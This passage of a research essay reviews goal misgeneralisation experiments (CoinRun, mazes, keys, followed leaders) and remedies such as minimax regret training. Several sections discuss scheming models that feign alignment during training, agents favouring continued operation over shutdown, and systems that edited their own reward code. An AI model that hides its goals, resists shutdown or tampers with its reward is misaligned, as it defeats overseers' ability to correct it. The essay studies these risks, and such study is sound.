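*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) treats a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state the agent could be in. A goal belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state that occurred in training, the trained agent's action is the best one for that goal. In CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always had a coin at the end, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

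They assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set, with every goal equally likely. They then imagine it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that the agent visits only once, while carrying on gives it access to n other states that it can visit repeatedly.

If shutting down is best under a compatible goal, we can swap that goal's reward for the shutdown state with its reward for any one of the n other states. The new goal is also compatible, because none of these states occurred in training. Under the new goal, the agent does better by carrying on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. For example, if a reward counts for 90% as much with each step of delay, collecting it at every step forever is worth ten times as much as collecting it once. Every compatible goal that favours shutdown therefore has n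 counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, or 90% if there are nine other states.

Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifications and hope that later work will relax them. They assume that the agent has learned a goal and cares a good deal about future rewards, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state from training. Most importantly, they draw the goal at random, treating goals the same way the simplest version of the counting argument does.

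The maze network shows why this is unrealistic. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. That training was compatible with countless strange goals, such as one that rewarded the network for reaching the bottom left corner whenever the cheese was anywhere else. A random draw would almost certainly pick one of these strange goals, and under most of them the network would have no particular tendency to go to the cheese or the top right corner. In fact, it usually went to one or the other. The theorem might still hold for a more realistic range of goals if most of them also gave the agent a reason to keep operating, but that would need a separate argument.

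The result is also weak evidence about a narrow network that has no choice between shutting down and continuing to run. A chess network, for example, outputs only chess moves, and none of them prevents anyone from switching it off.

### A model that knows it is in training

So far, training has failed to distinguish between goals only where they happened to lead to the same behaviour. A model that understands its training could deliberately behave as if it had the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable system with misaligned goals would behave as people want for as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. It would therefore earn high reward in training, which would reinforce its misaligned goals.

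Suppose two such models have different goals, but both can predict which answers training rewards and deliberately give those answers. Their answers and rewards are the same, so training doesn't favour either goal. If one model is better at predicting which answers will score well, training will favour that ability. Optimisation pressure would then improve the models' capabilities without correcting their goals. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay concluded that every goal is compatible with training for a model like this.

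Carlsmith argues that if good behaviour no longer depends on which long-term goal a model has, nothing keeps that goal fixed, and it might drift as training continues. A model that behaves well to protect its goal may then fail to protect it. He compares this to someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. By the end, they might prefer different charities or be obsessed with bricks.

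The goals a model had before it understood its training also matter. Pursuing those goals had to earn reward directly, so they were probably close to what training rewarded. If a model wants round gold things and loses reward by pursuing ones that are not coins, the easiest correction may be to make it want coins. Turning it into a schemer would mean extending its goal far into the future and adding the necessary planning, in small steps that each increase reward. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent can easily do this, but does not rule it out. Because so many long-term goals could motivate scheming, he worries that gradient descent might easily reach one of them.

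None of this applies to a typical narrow network, because it has no information about its training. A chess network can't play well to protect some other aim, because it can't learn that playing badly would lead anyone to change it. If it valued capturing pieces more than winning, it would make greedy moves in positions that called for a sacrifice and lose some of those games, and training would push against the preference. Chess has many such positions, so training can test rival goals within the game quite thoroughly. The commenter who defended counting arguments for capable schemers agreed that these arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if this kind of scheming is impossible.

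### From possible to probable

Researchers still disagree widely about how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope put the chance that it will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), agrees with them that the counting argument is almost no evidence for scheming, while Carlsmith gives it substantial weight.

They agree that a network could do perfectly in training with an unintended goal. The 16 rules show that this is possible, but not how probable it is. In that example, the way the engineers coded the features decided which rule the network learned. For a real network, any estimate of the probability has to rest on evidence about which goals its architecture, data and training method tend to produce.

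## What did the experiments on goal misgeneralisation find?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from networks trained to play simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks on levels where a proxy coincided with the intended goal, then tested them on levels where it did not. They distinguished two ways a network can fail out of distribution, meaning in kinds of situations that did not occur in training. In capability misgeneralisation, the network acts incompetently, for instance by getting stuck or wandering about. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

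A fix for one kind of failure can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better model should help if the system fails because it predicts the world badly, but if its estimate of reward is biased, the better model will make it pursue the wrong thing more competently.

### A coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a network to play from the pixels on the screen. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went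 on to the end of the level.

The layouts varied too much for the network to succeed by memorising a few routes, but in all of them reaching the coin still meant reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation requires both training varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations and a proxy that correlates with the reward only in training. Without the variety, networks tend to memorise sequences of actions and then act incompetently in new situations. Even when both conditions hold, a network might learn the intended goal. The researchers expect training to favour a proxy when it is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often than it earns reward.

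The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the 100,000 levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger proportions helped more. This fits the three-feature task, where only new kinds of example could separate the rules. However, the researchers could apply this remedy only because they already knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level.

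### How completely did the agent ignore the coin?

An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would collect if they were invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of a level missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

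That influence was probably small. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different scoring method and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that ignored the screen and chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Someone who knew only how often the agent collected the coin might easily have concluded that it was trying to reach the coin.

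Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for a representation of the coin inside an agent trained in the same way. They trained a second program to decide, at each step, whether the agent or an expert should choose the move. One version of this program, which received the image on the screen, called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another version, which received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This version seemed to be responding to ledges, where coins often lay.

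Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because ledges may have been easier for the second program to use, and earlier layers might contain information about the coin that the later layer lacks. But the conclusion is plausible, because when the coin was always beside the wall, the network could earn full reward without distinguishing a wall with a coin from a wall without one. If it did not learn to distinguish them, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin, since it barely detects the coin.

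The agent's uncertainty is evidence for the same conclusion. Trinh and colleagues found that the agent was usually least certain which action to take at the far right wall, and was rarely as uncertain when it met a coin in the middle of the level. They suggest that it may have detected that there was no coin at the wall. A simpler explanation is that training levels always ended at the wall, so the network never learned what to do after reaching it.

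### Corners and colours

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze game where the agent, a mouse, earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Larger regions gave better results, but unless the region was quite large, the agents still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese, even though going there no longer guaranteed finding it.

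Mini and colleagues studied one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region of squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Using three distances measured in each maze, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese 82% of the time. So training with a little variation in the cheese's position produced a mixture of the intended goal and the proxy.

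In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on position. They then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The obvious interpretation is that it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

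Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation. The game shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20%. They therefore built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. They trained the first 100 the same way, except that each started from different random weights and saw a different random selection of mazes. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well.

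When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of these agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The reason seems to be how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network can therefore find a yellow line using only the green numbers, or only the red ones. On a black background, a network that relies on green cannot detect a red line, but it can detect a yellow gem. A network that relies on red likewise cannot detect a green line.

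Nothing in the training strongly favoured one choice, so chance could decide it. To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared each agent's preferences in two tests. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they relied on green. But this accounted for only about 56% of the variation between agents, so something else was affecting their choices too. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

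This is the clearest experimental case of the problem in step 3, because the same procedure produced networks that did equally well in training but went to different objects afterwards. It also shows that we may learn little about an agent from a name such as "the colour goal". An experimenter who tested only red lines might have predicted that an agent would also ignore green ones, and often been wrong.

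### Keys that open nothing

In another game, the proxy was something the agent needed to get the reward, whereas the earlier proxies appeared together with the reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, so the agent had to collect keys first, but collecting them brought no reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable.

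The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them and collecting the rest delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the ones it already had.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys were at first a means of opening chests, but the agent pursued them even when they no longer helped with that. This is a small example of a network treating a means as an end, though the agent may never have represented keys as a means. It may have learned only to pick up every key, which worked well in training.

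### Two proxies in one network

PPO trains a network with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The two parts share the layers that process the image. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but after training the actor can play without them. Langosco and colleagues tested the two parts of the CoinRun network separately.

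The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The evidence suggests that the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end.

The researchers changed the final wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall. Instead, it ran through and carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, so the actor was usually moving the agent away from the place with the highest estimate.

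The critic is the part of the CoinRun agent's network that looks most like an internal objective, because it assigns values to situations. But it had learned a different proxy from the one the actor's behaviour revealed, so the critic's estimates would have led to the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour at the wall. Leela's chess network shows a similar mismatch when it plays a move that leads to a position it rates lower than the alternative.

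The wall test also makes it harder to say what the agent's goal was, even in the behavioural sense. The agent got past obstacles, but "move right" is a direction that it could never finish following. We could call this a goal with no end, or a habit of running right combined with skill at jumping.

### Goal or habit?

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that would settle such questions from behaviour. They adapted a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two explanations of a system's trajectory, the sequence of what it observes and does. One explanation treats the system as an agent that acts to achieve some goal. The other treats it as a device that reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

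P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

p_agent(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ if the system were pursuing a goal with occasional mistakes, averaged over a list of goals. p_device(τ) is calculated the same way for a collection of reaction rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the system ran in circles, the device explanation fitted much better, because a few reactions predict circling and heading for a balloon does not explain it. When the system went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times more probable than the device explanation did. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classed as an agent, because that balloon was difficult to reach. Both explanations fitted random movement badly, and a system that moved randomly was rated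 92% likely to be a device.

Under the definition that Langosco and colleagues give, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new situation and the agent explanation fits its behaviour better on average. They checked this on a grid of 20 squares by 20, using four kinds of path. Lower numbers in the middle two columns mean a better explanation:

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of agent |
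|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, and the path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, but the path leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, and the path wanders at random unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal both moved, and the path leads to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralisation. Its two numbers differ by 15.9, so the agent explanation makes the path e^15.9, or about eight million, times more probable than the device explanation does. The third row shows capability misgeneralisation, where the device explanation does better.

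The researchers generated these paths by fixed rules to imitate each kind of behaviour, and no network learned them, so the exercise shows only that the test can tell clear cases apart. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose a useful list of possible goals. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent, so the claim that this agent pursues a goal rests on experiments such as the one with the wall.

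The answer also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case, because "keep the temperature close to the setting" and "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a much clearer case of having a goal. It played well even without search, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of its behaviour than a list of its weights. The test therefore identifies goals only in the behavioural sense and leaves open whether the network represents one.

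*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as either an agent or a device. Suppose a mouse has to go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score for pursuing cheese is 0.19, compared with 0 for moving at random and 0.69 for always going to the cheese. A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable.

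### Following the wrong leader

The name "goal misgeneralisation" comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a DeepMind paper that looked for the problem in a wider range of systems. The team's most persuasive example, described in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), arose by accident in earlier work on how agents learn from one another. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new one too, and kept following it while losing reward.

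The agent could observe these losses, so this case is also relevant to whether networks learn to pursue reward itself. The two-lever network changed its behaviour after a few failures because doing so had been useful in training. In the sphere task, following the expert had always worked during training, so training did little to teach the network what to do when following stopped earning reward.

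In another experiment, researchers prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model first had to ask for the values of the unknowns. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were no unknowns, it still asked at least one needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The failure involved no reward and no change to the weights, so goal misgeneralisation, if this is a case of it, does not require reinforcement learning.

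It is doubtful that Gopher had a goal here. The researchers were looking for a system that valued gathering information for its own sake, and Gopher's behaviour fits that description, but it equally fits "ask a question before answering", a simple rule that a device could follow. Nothing prevented Gopher from asking its question, so the experiment didn't test whether it would persist. The agent that followed the wrong leader is a better candidate for having a goal, since it had to keep adjusting its path to stay with the leader.

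*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to *Goal Misgeneralization*, describes two more experiments in simple grid worlds. In one, monsters made shields very important during short training games. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples. In the other, an agent that never stopped learning became so good at chopping down trees that it wiped them out, when it would have done better to leave some to regrow. The trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. According to the post, if the trees had been unable to return, further learning could not have repaired the damage.

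The tree example is a counterexample to the suggestion that continual training would solve the problem. A system that keeps training still acts on what it learned earlier, so each new situation is in effect a test. An agent can also create the new situation itself, as this one did when it learned to chop trees faster than they could grow.

The post describes how the team obtained its examples, including attempts that failed. In the shield game, agents first learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also spent a long time trying to get a never-ending version of the shield game to work, but failed and replaced it with the simpler tree game. In another test, they checked whether a language model that had learned to summarise news would invent facts when summarising essays that contained few. It sometimes did, but they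 left this example out because the model's behaviour seemed generally odd rather than like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they don't measure how often it does, partly because Langosco and colleagues chose games in which a proxy was available and then removed the connection between the proxy and the reward. Shah and colleagues invited further work on how likely the problem is in practice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict agents' behaviour from their training, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a remedy.

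### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A badly specified reward can lead to similar behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by how well the behaviour scores. Unintended behaviour scores highly when the reward is badly specified, but in goal misgeneralisation it scores poorly on the reward used in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, earns nothing by running past the coin.

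*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes incorrect specifications from underspecified ones, for which several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. The second maze shows that an underspecified reward can leave the right answer unclear. In every training maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, and nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers cared about lines.

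The distinction is difficult to apply to language models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model seems to have pursued helpfulness where it should have refused, but it may have been rewarded for doing so, because OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first. When the DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's developers how the raters would have scored such answers, the developers guessed that some would have given high marks and others low ones.

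*More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to InstructGPT's detailed advice. If so, the advice is an example of goal misgeneralisation, and if not, the specification was flawed. Nobody knows the answer for InstructGPT, and according to the post, such questions will probably get harder as systems and their training become more complex.

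The two problems can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which developers rewarded systems for minor faults, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The trained systems occasionally went further and changed the code that calculated their reward. The original rewards were incorrect, but they had not specifically taught the systems to do this.

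### Goals within the game

All the proxy goals that Langosco and colleagues found concerned things in the training environment. Their agents ran right, went to corners, approached yellow objects or collected keys. The goals of the DeepMind team's grid-world agents likewise involved only shields and trees. These goals differed from the intended ones, but none extended to anything outside the task.

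The CoinRun tests could show whether the agent preferred the coin or the end of the level, but not whether it would have interfered with the computer that kept score. The agent can only run and jump, and the new levels contained the same kinds of object as the old ones.

Langosco and colleagues also state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their networks had no memory, and a network can run to the right past obstacles without comparing possible plans. A network can pursue the wrong thing without internal search. It can also search and still pursue the intended goal, as the Sokoban network does when it tries to put the boxes on their targets.

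Shah and colleagues connect their examples with the more serious danger of a capable system that hides an undesired goal during training. The game experiments are relevant because they show networks with different goals earning the same reward. But the CoinRun agent did not hide its goal. It made visible mistakes in the few training levels that had the coin in a different place, and training could correct them.

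## Can the goal an agent will pursue be predicted or corrected from its training?

Langosco and colleagues learned which goals their agents pursued by testing them after training. It would be better to predict which goal a training procedure will produce, or to prevent the wrong one. Researchers have made progress on both since 2025, mostly with agents in small mazes.

### Preferences that training did not require

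In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 298 agents to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Some mazes contained a distractor that earned nothing.

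The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at every pair.

An agent that has only learned to reach red crosses might do anything when it meets a blue ring and a black plus sign. To find out whether the agents' choices were at least consistent, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

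1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A leads object B by 200 points, the agent has a 76% probability of choosing A over B. If B also leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400, and the probability of choosing A over C is 91%. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. For 89.73% of these remaining pairs, excluding near ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this.

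Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, though one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Preferences from the first training stage also persisted after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change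 the agent's final preferences considerably.

The experiments with the yellow gem suggest that shape may not matter more than colour in other settings. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents given the same kind of training could develop different preferences. Brown and Young reply that comparing many similar sequences partly makes up for not repeating each one.

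### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Give all ten numbers, w, the same starting value.
2. Calculate the value of the training object, v = φ · Sw. Here φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each of the others. S is a table that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
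3. Convert this value into the probability that the agent reaches the object, e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Adjust w by small gradient steps that raise this probability. An extra term, with strength τ, stops the probability from approaching 1, because real agents are imperfect. Without distractors, the steps level off when v reaches 1/τ.
5. For a second stage, repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new object, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
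6. To predict a choice between two objects, calculate e^v for each. The probabilities of reaching the first object, the second object and neither are in proportion to these two numbers and 1.

The table S, τ and the starting value together contain 57 adjustable numbers, which all the agents share. Brown and Young fitted these numbers to the choices they had observed.

A simplified example shows why the order of training can matter. Suppose that every feature starts with a value of 0, training on one feature never affects another, shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, and each stage ends when its object is worth 3. The values after training are then:

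| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red a value of 1 and diamonds a value of 2. The red cross therefore starts the second stage worth 1, and training adds 2 more, split between red and crosses. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamonds, so a red diamond ends up worth 3.67 and a red cross 3. Given both, this agent would go to the red diamond, its old target, about 65% of the time. If the objects had been a blue diamond and a red cross, which have no feature in common, the order would have made no difference. Brown and Young likewise saw no strong effect of order in such cases.

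The researchers measured the method's error as the distance between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match. On training sequences they had not used to choose the 57 numbers, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.207 for a version of the method that used only the last stage. When they fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the results of two-stage training with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

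When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the cases with a clear preference. Excluding attempts that reached neither object lowered this to 79.03%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

The method depends on researchers choosing the right features in advance and having tested many similar agents. The right features are obvious in a maze of coloured shapes. But someone who described CoinRun levels by their coins, monsters and lava would have left out the wall at the end, and could not have predicted that the agent would run to it.

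### Why a proxy may come first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use singular learning theory to predict the order in which an agent learns different policies. They study an idealised learner that spreads its probability over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, it favours regions of weights where the following sum is low:

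nG + λ log n

G is the policy's regret, how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy, and λ measures its complexity. When n is small, a simple policy can have the lowest sum even if it performs worse. As n grows, regret counts for more, and the learner switches to the better policy when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

Suppose heading for the cheese in a maze has a complexity 10 higher than heading for the corner, but earns 0.1 more reward per episode. The switch from the corner to the cheese then comes after about 650 episodes. If mazes with the cheese outside the corner become ten times rarer, the difference in reward falls to 0.01 and the switch takes about 9,100 episodes.

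Elliott and colleagues tested the general prediction by using REINFORCE to train a simulated mouse on an open grid. In one version, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first, the mouse moved up and left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated complexity rose.

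Nobody has worked out exactly how this idealised learner relates to gradient descent, so the formula can't predict how long a real network will take to learn the intended goal. But the experiment suggests that a network that pursues a proxy may be at an early stage of learning that goal. It may stay at that stage if training rarely includes situations where the two goals differ.

### Training for the worst case

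*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proposes making these rare situations count for more. The method relies on a policy's regret in each individual level, or game layout:

regret = best possible expected reward in the level − the policy's expected reward in it

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training mazes have the cheese in the corner and 10 have it elsewhere, and that reaching the cheese earns 1 point. One agent heads for the cheese but gets lost in 2% of mazes of each kind, so it averages 0.98. Another always goes to the corner, so it finds the cheese in all but the 10 unusual mazes and averages 0.99. Ordinary training, which maximises average reward, would favour the second agent. But that agent's regret is 1 in each of the unusual mazes, while the first agent's regret averages 0.02 in both kinds of maze.

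Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An automatic adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that always went to the corner would soon be training mostly in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it would get no reward until it changed its behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can come within a small margin of the best average reward in training and still pursue the proxy perfectly in new levels, if the proportion of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal is no larger than that margin. They also prove that any policy within a given margin of the smallest worst-case regret comes within that margin of the best average reward after training, however common each kind of level is then. The first result shows only that ordinary training can fail, because it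 doesn't account for which policies networks tend to learn.

Selecting levels for high regret gives the adversary no incentive to choose unsolvable mazes, where walls completely block the way to the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in such a maze, so no policy could have done better than the agent, and the regret is zero. Selecting levels where the agent earns little reward does not rule these mazes out. When the researchers tried this alternative in one game, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels in most of their tests, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

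The researchers compared the methods in three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, most levels had three keys and ten chests, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests.

In the corner and key games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the levels separated the proxy from the goal. About 1% was enough in the dish game, and moving the coin in 2% of levels had been enough in CoinRun. All the minimax regret methods worked at 1% in the corner game, and the best combination worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the goal.

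Even after 1.5 billion steps in the dish game, ordinary training prevented goal misgeneralisation less well than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The format of the input can also matter, as it did in the dish game. The researchers had given the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish a more attractive proxy. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the problem. The extra copies made much less difference to the regret-based methods. Input format also mattered in the three-feature task, where larger numbers for one feature decided which rule the network learned.

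### Where minimax regret fell short

The best combination used an algorithm that solved every maze to find the best possible reward, so the adversary could calculate regret accurately. Developers will rarely have such an algorithm. Without it, the researchers estimated the best possible reward as the highest reward an agent had earned in that level. This estimate is too low if no agent has yet played the level well.

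The problem was severe in the key game. Agents seldom earned high rewards by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate gave these levels low regret and the adversary neglected them. With this estimate, one of the minimax methods did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a better estimate and reports that it consistently improves the performance of such methods.

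The adversary also has to find the unusual levels. The main versions could select existing levels or make small changes to them, but could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the proxy from the goal, so they failed when training contained no such levels. When the researchers allowed the adversary to move the cheese anywhere, it prevented the problem even when training started without any. Someone still had to recognise that the cheese's position was worth changing.

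Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in unusual levels. This is easy to guarantee in a game about reaching cheese, but developers of other systems may not have thought about what they want in rare situations. If the reward is wrong in those situations, training more on them could teach the wrong goal more effectively.

### Other remedies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives another example of training that fits two goals. A system trained to judge whether code is correct might instead learn to predict what a human engineer would say, even if every label is accurate. Developers must then find cases where the engineer would be wrong, or get information about the goal from another source.

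*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used a language model as that source. The researchers paused the training of a maze agent, gave GPT-4 a description of the setup with examples of the agent's routes, and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, asked GPT-4 which of two routes was better, and trained a reward model on its answers. Finally, they resumed the agent's training in the original mazes with this new reward.

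The researchers varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training. Their method improved results in new mazes for seven sizes and made no difference for three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, which makes sense because every route to the corner then also led to the cheese. GPT-4 had identified the problem, but the agent never trained in a maze where the new reward could correct it.

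Armstrong and colleagues asked a person to choose between possible goals instead. Their agent for CoinRun trained on the usual levels and then observed new ones without receiving any reward. It produced two candidate reward functions and, for each, images of situations that would score highly. A person could pick the images that showed the intended goal, and the agent then trained in the new levels using its own estimate of the chosen reward. This works only if the correct goal is among the candidates and a person can recognise it from the images.

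An agent can also ask for help while it is in use. Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But because it was most uncertain at the far wall, it usually asked only after running past the coin. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may not be uncertain when it goes wrong. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced tests for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with experts during training and must learn when to hand over control.

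### Does the same approach work for language models?

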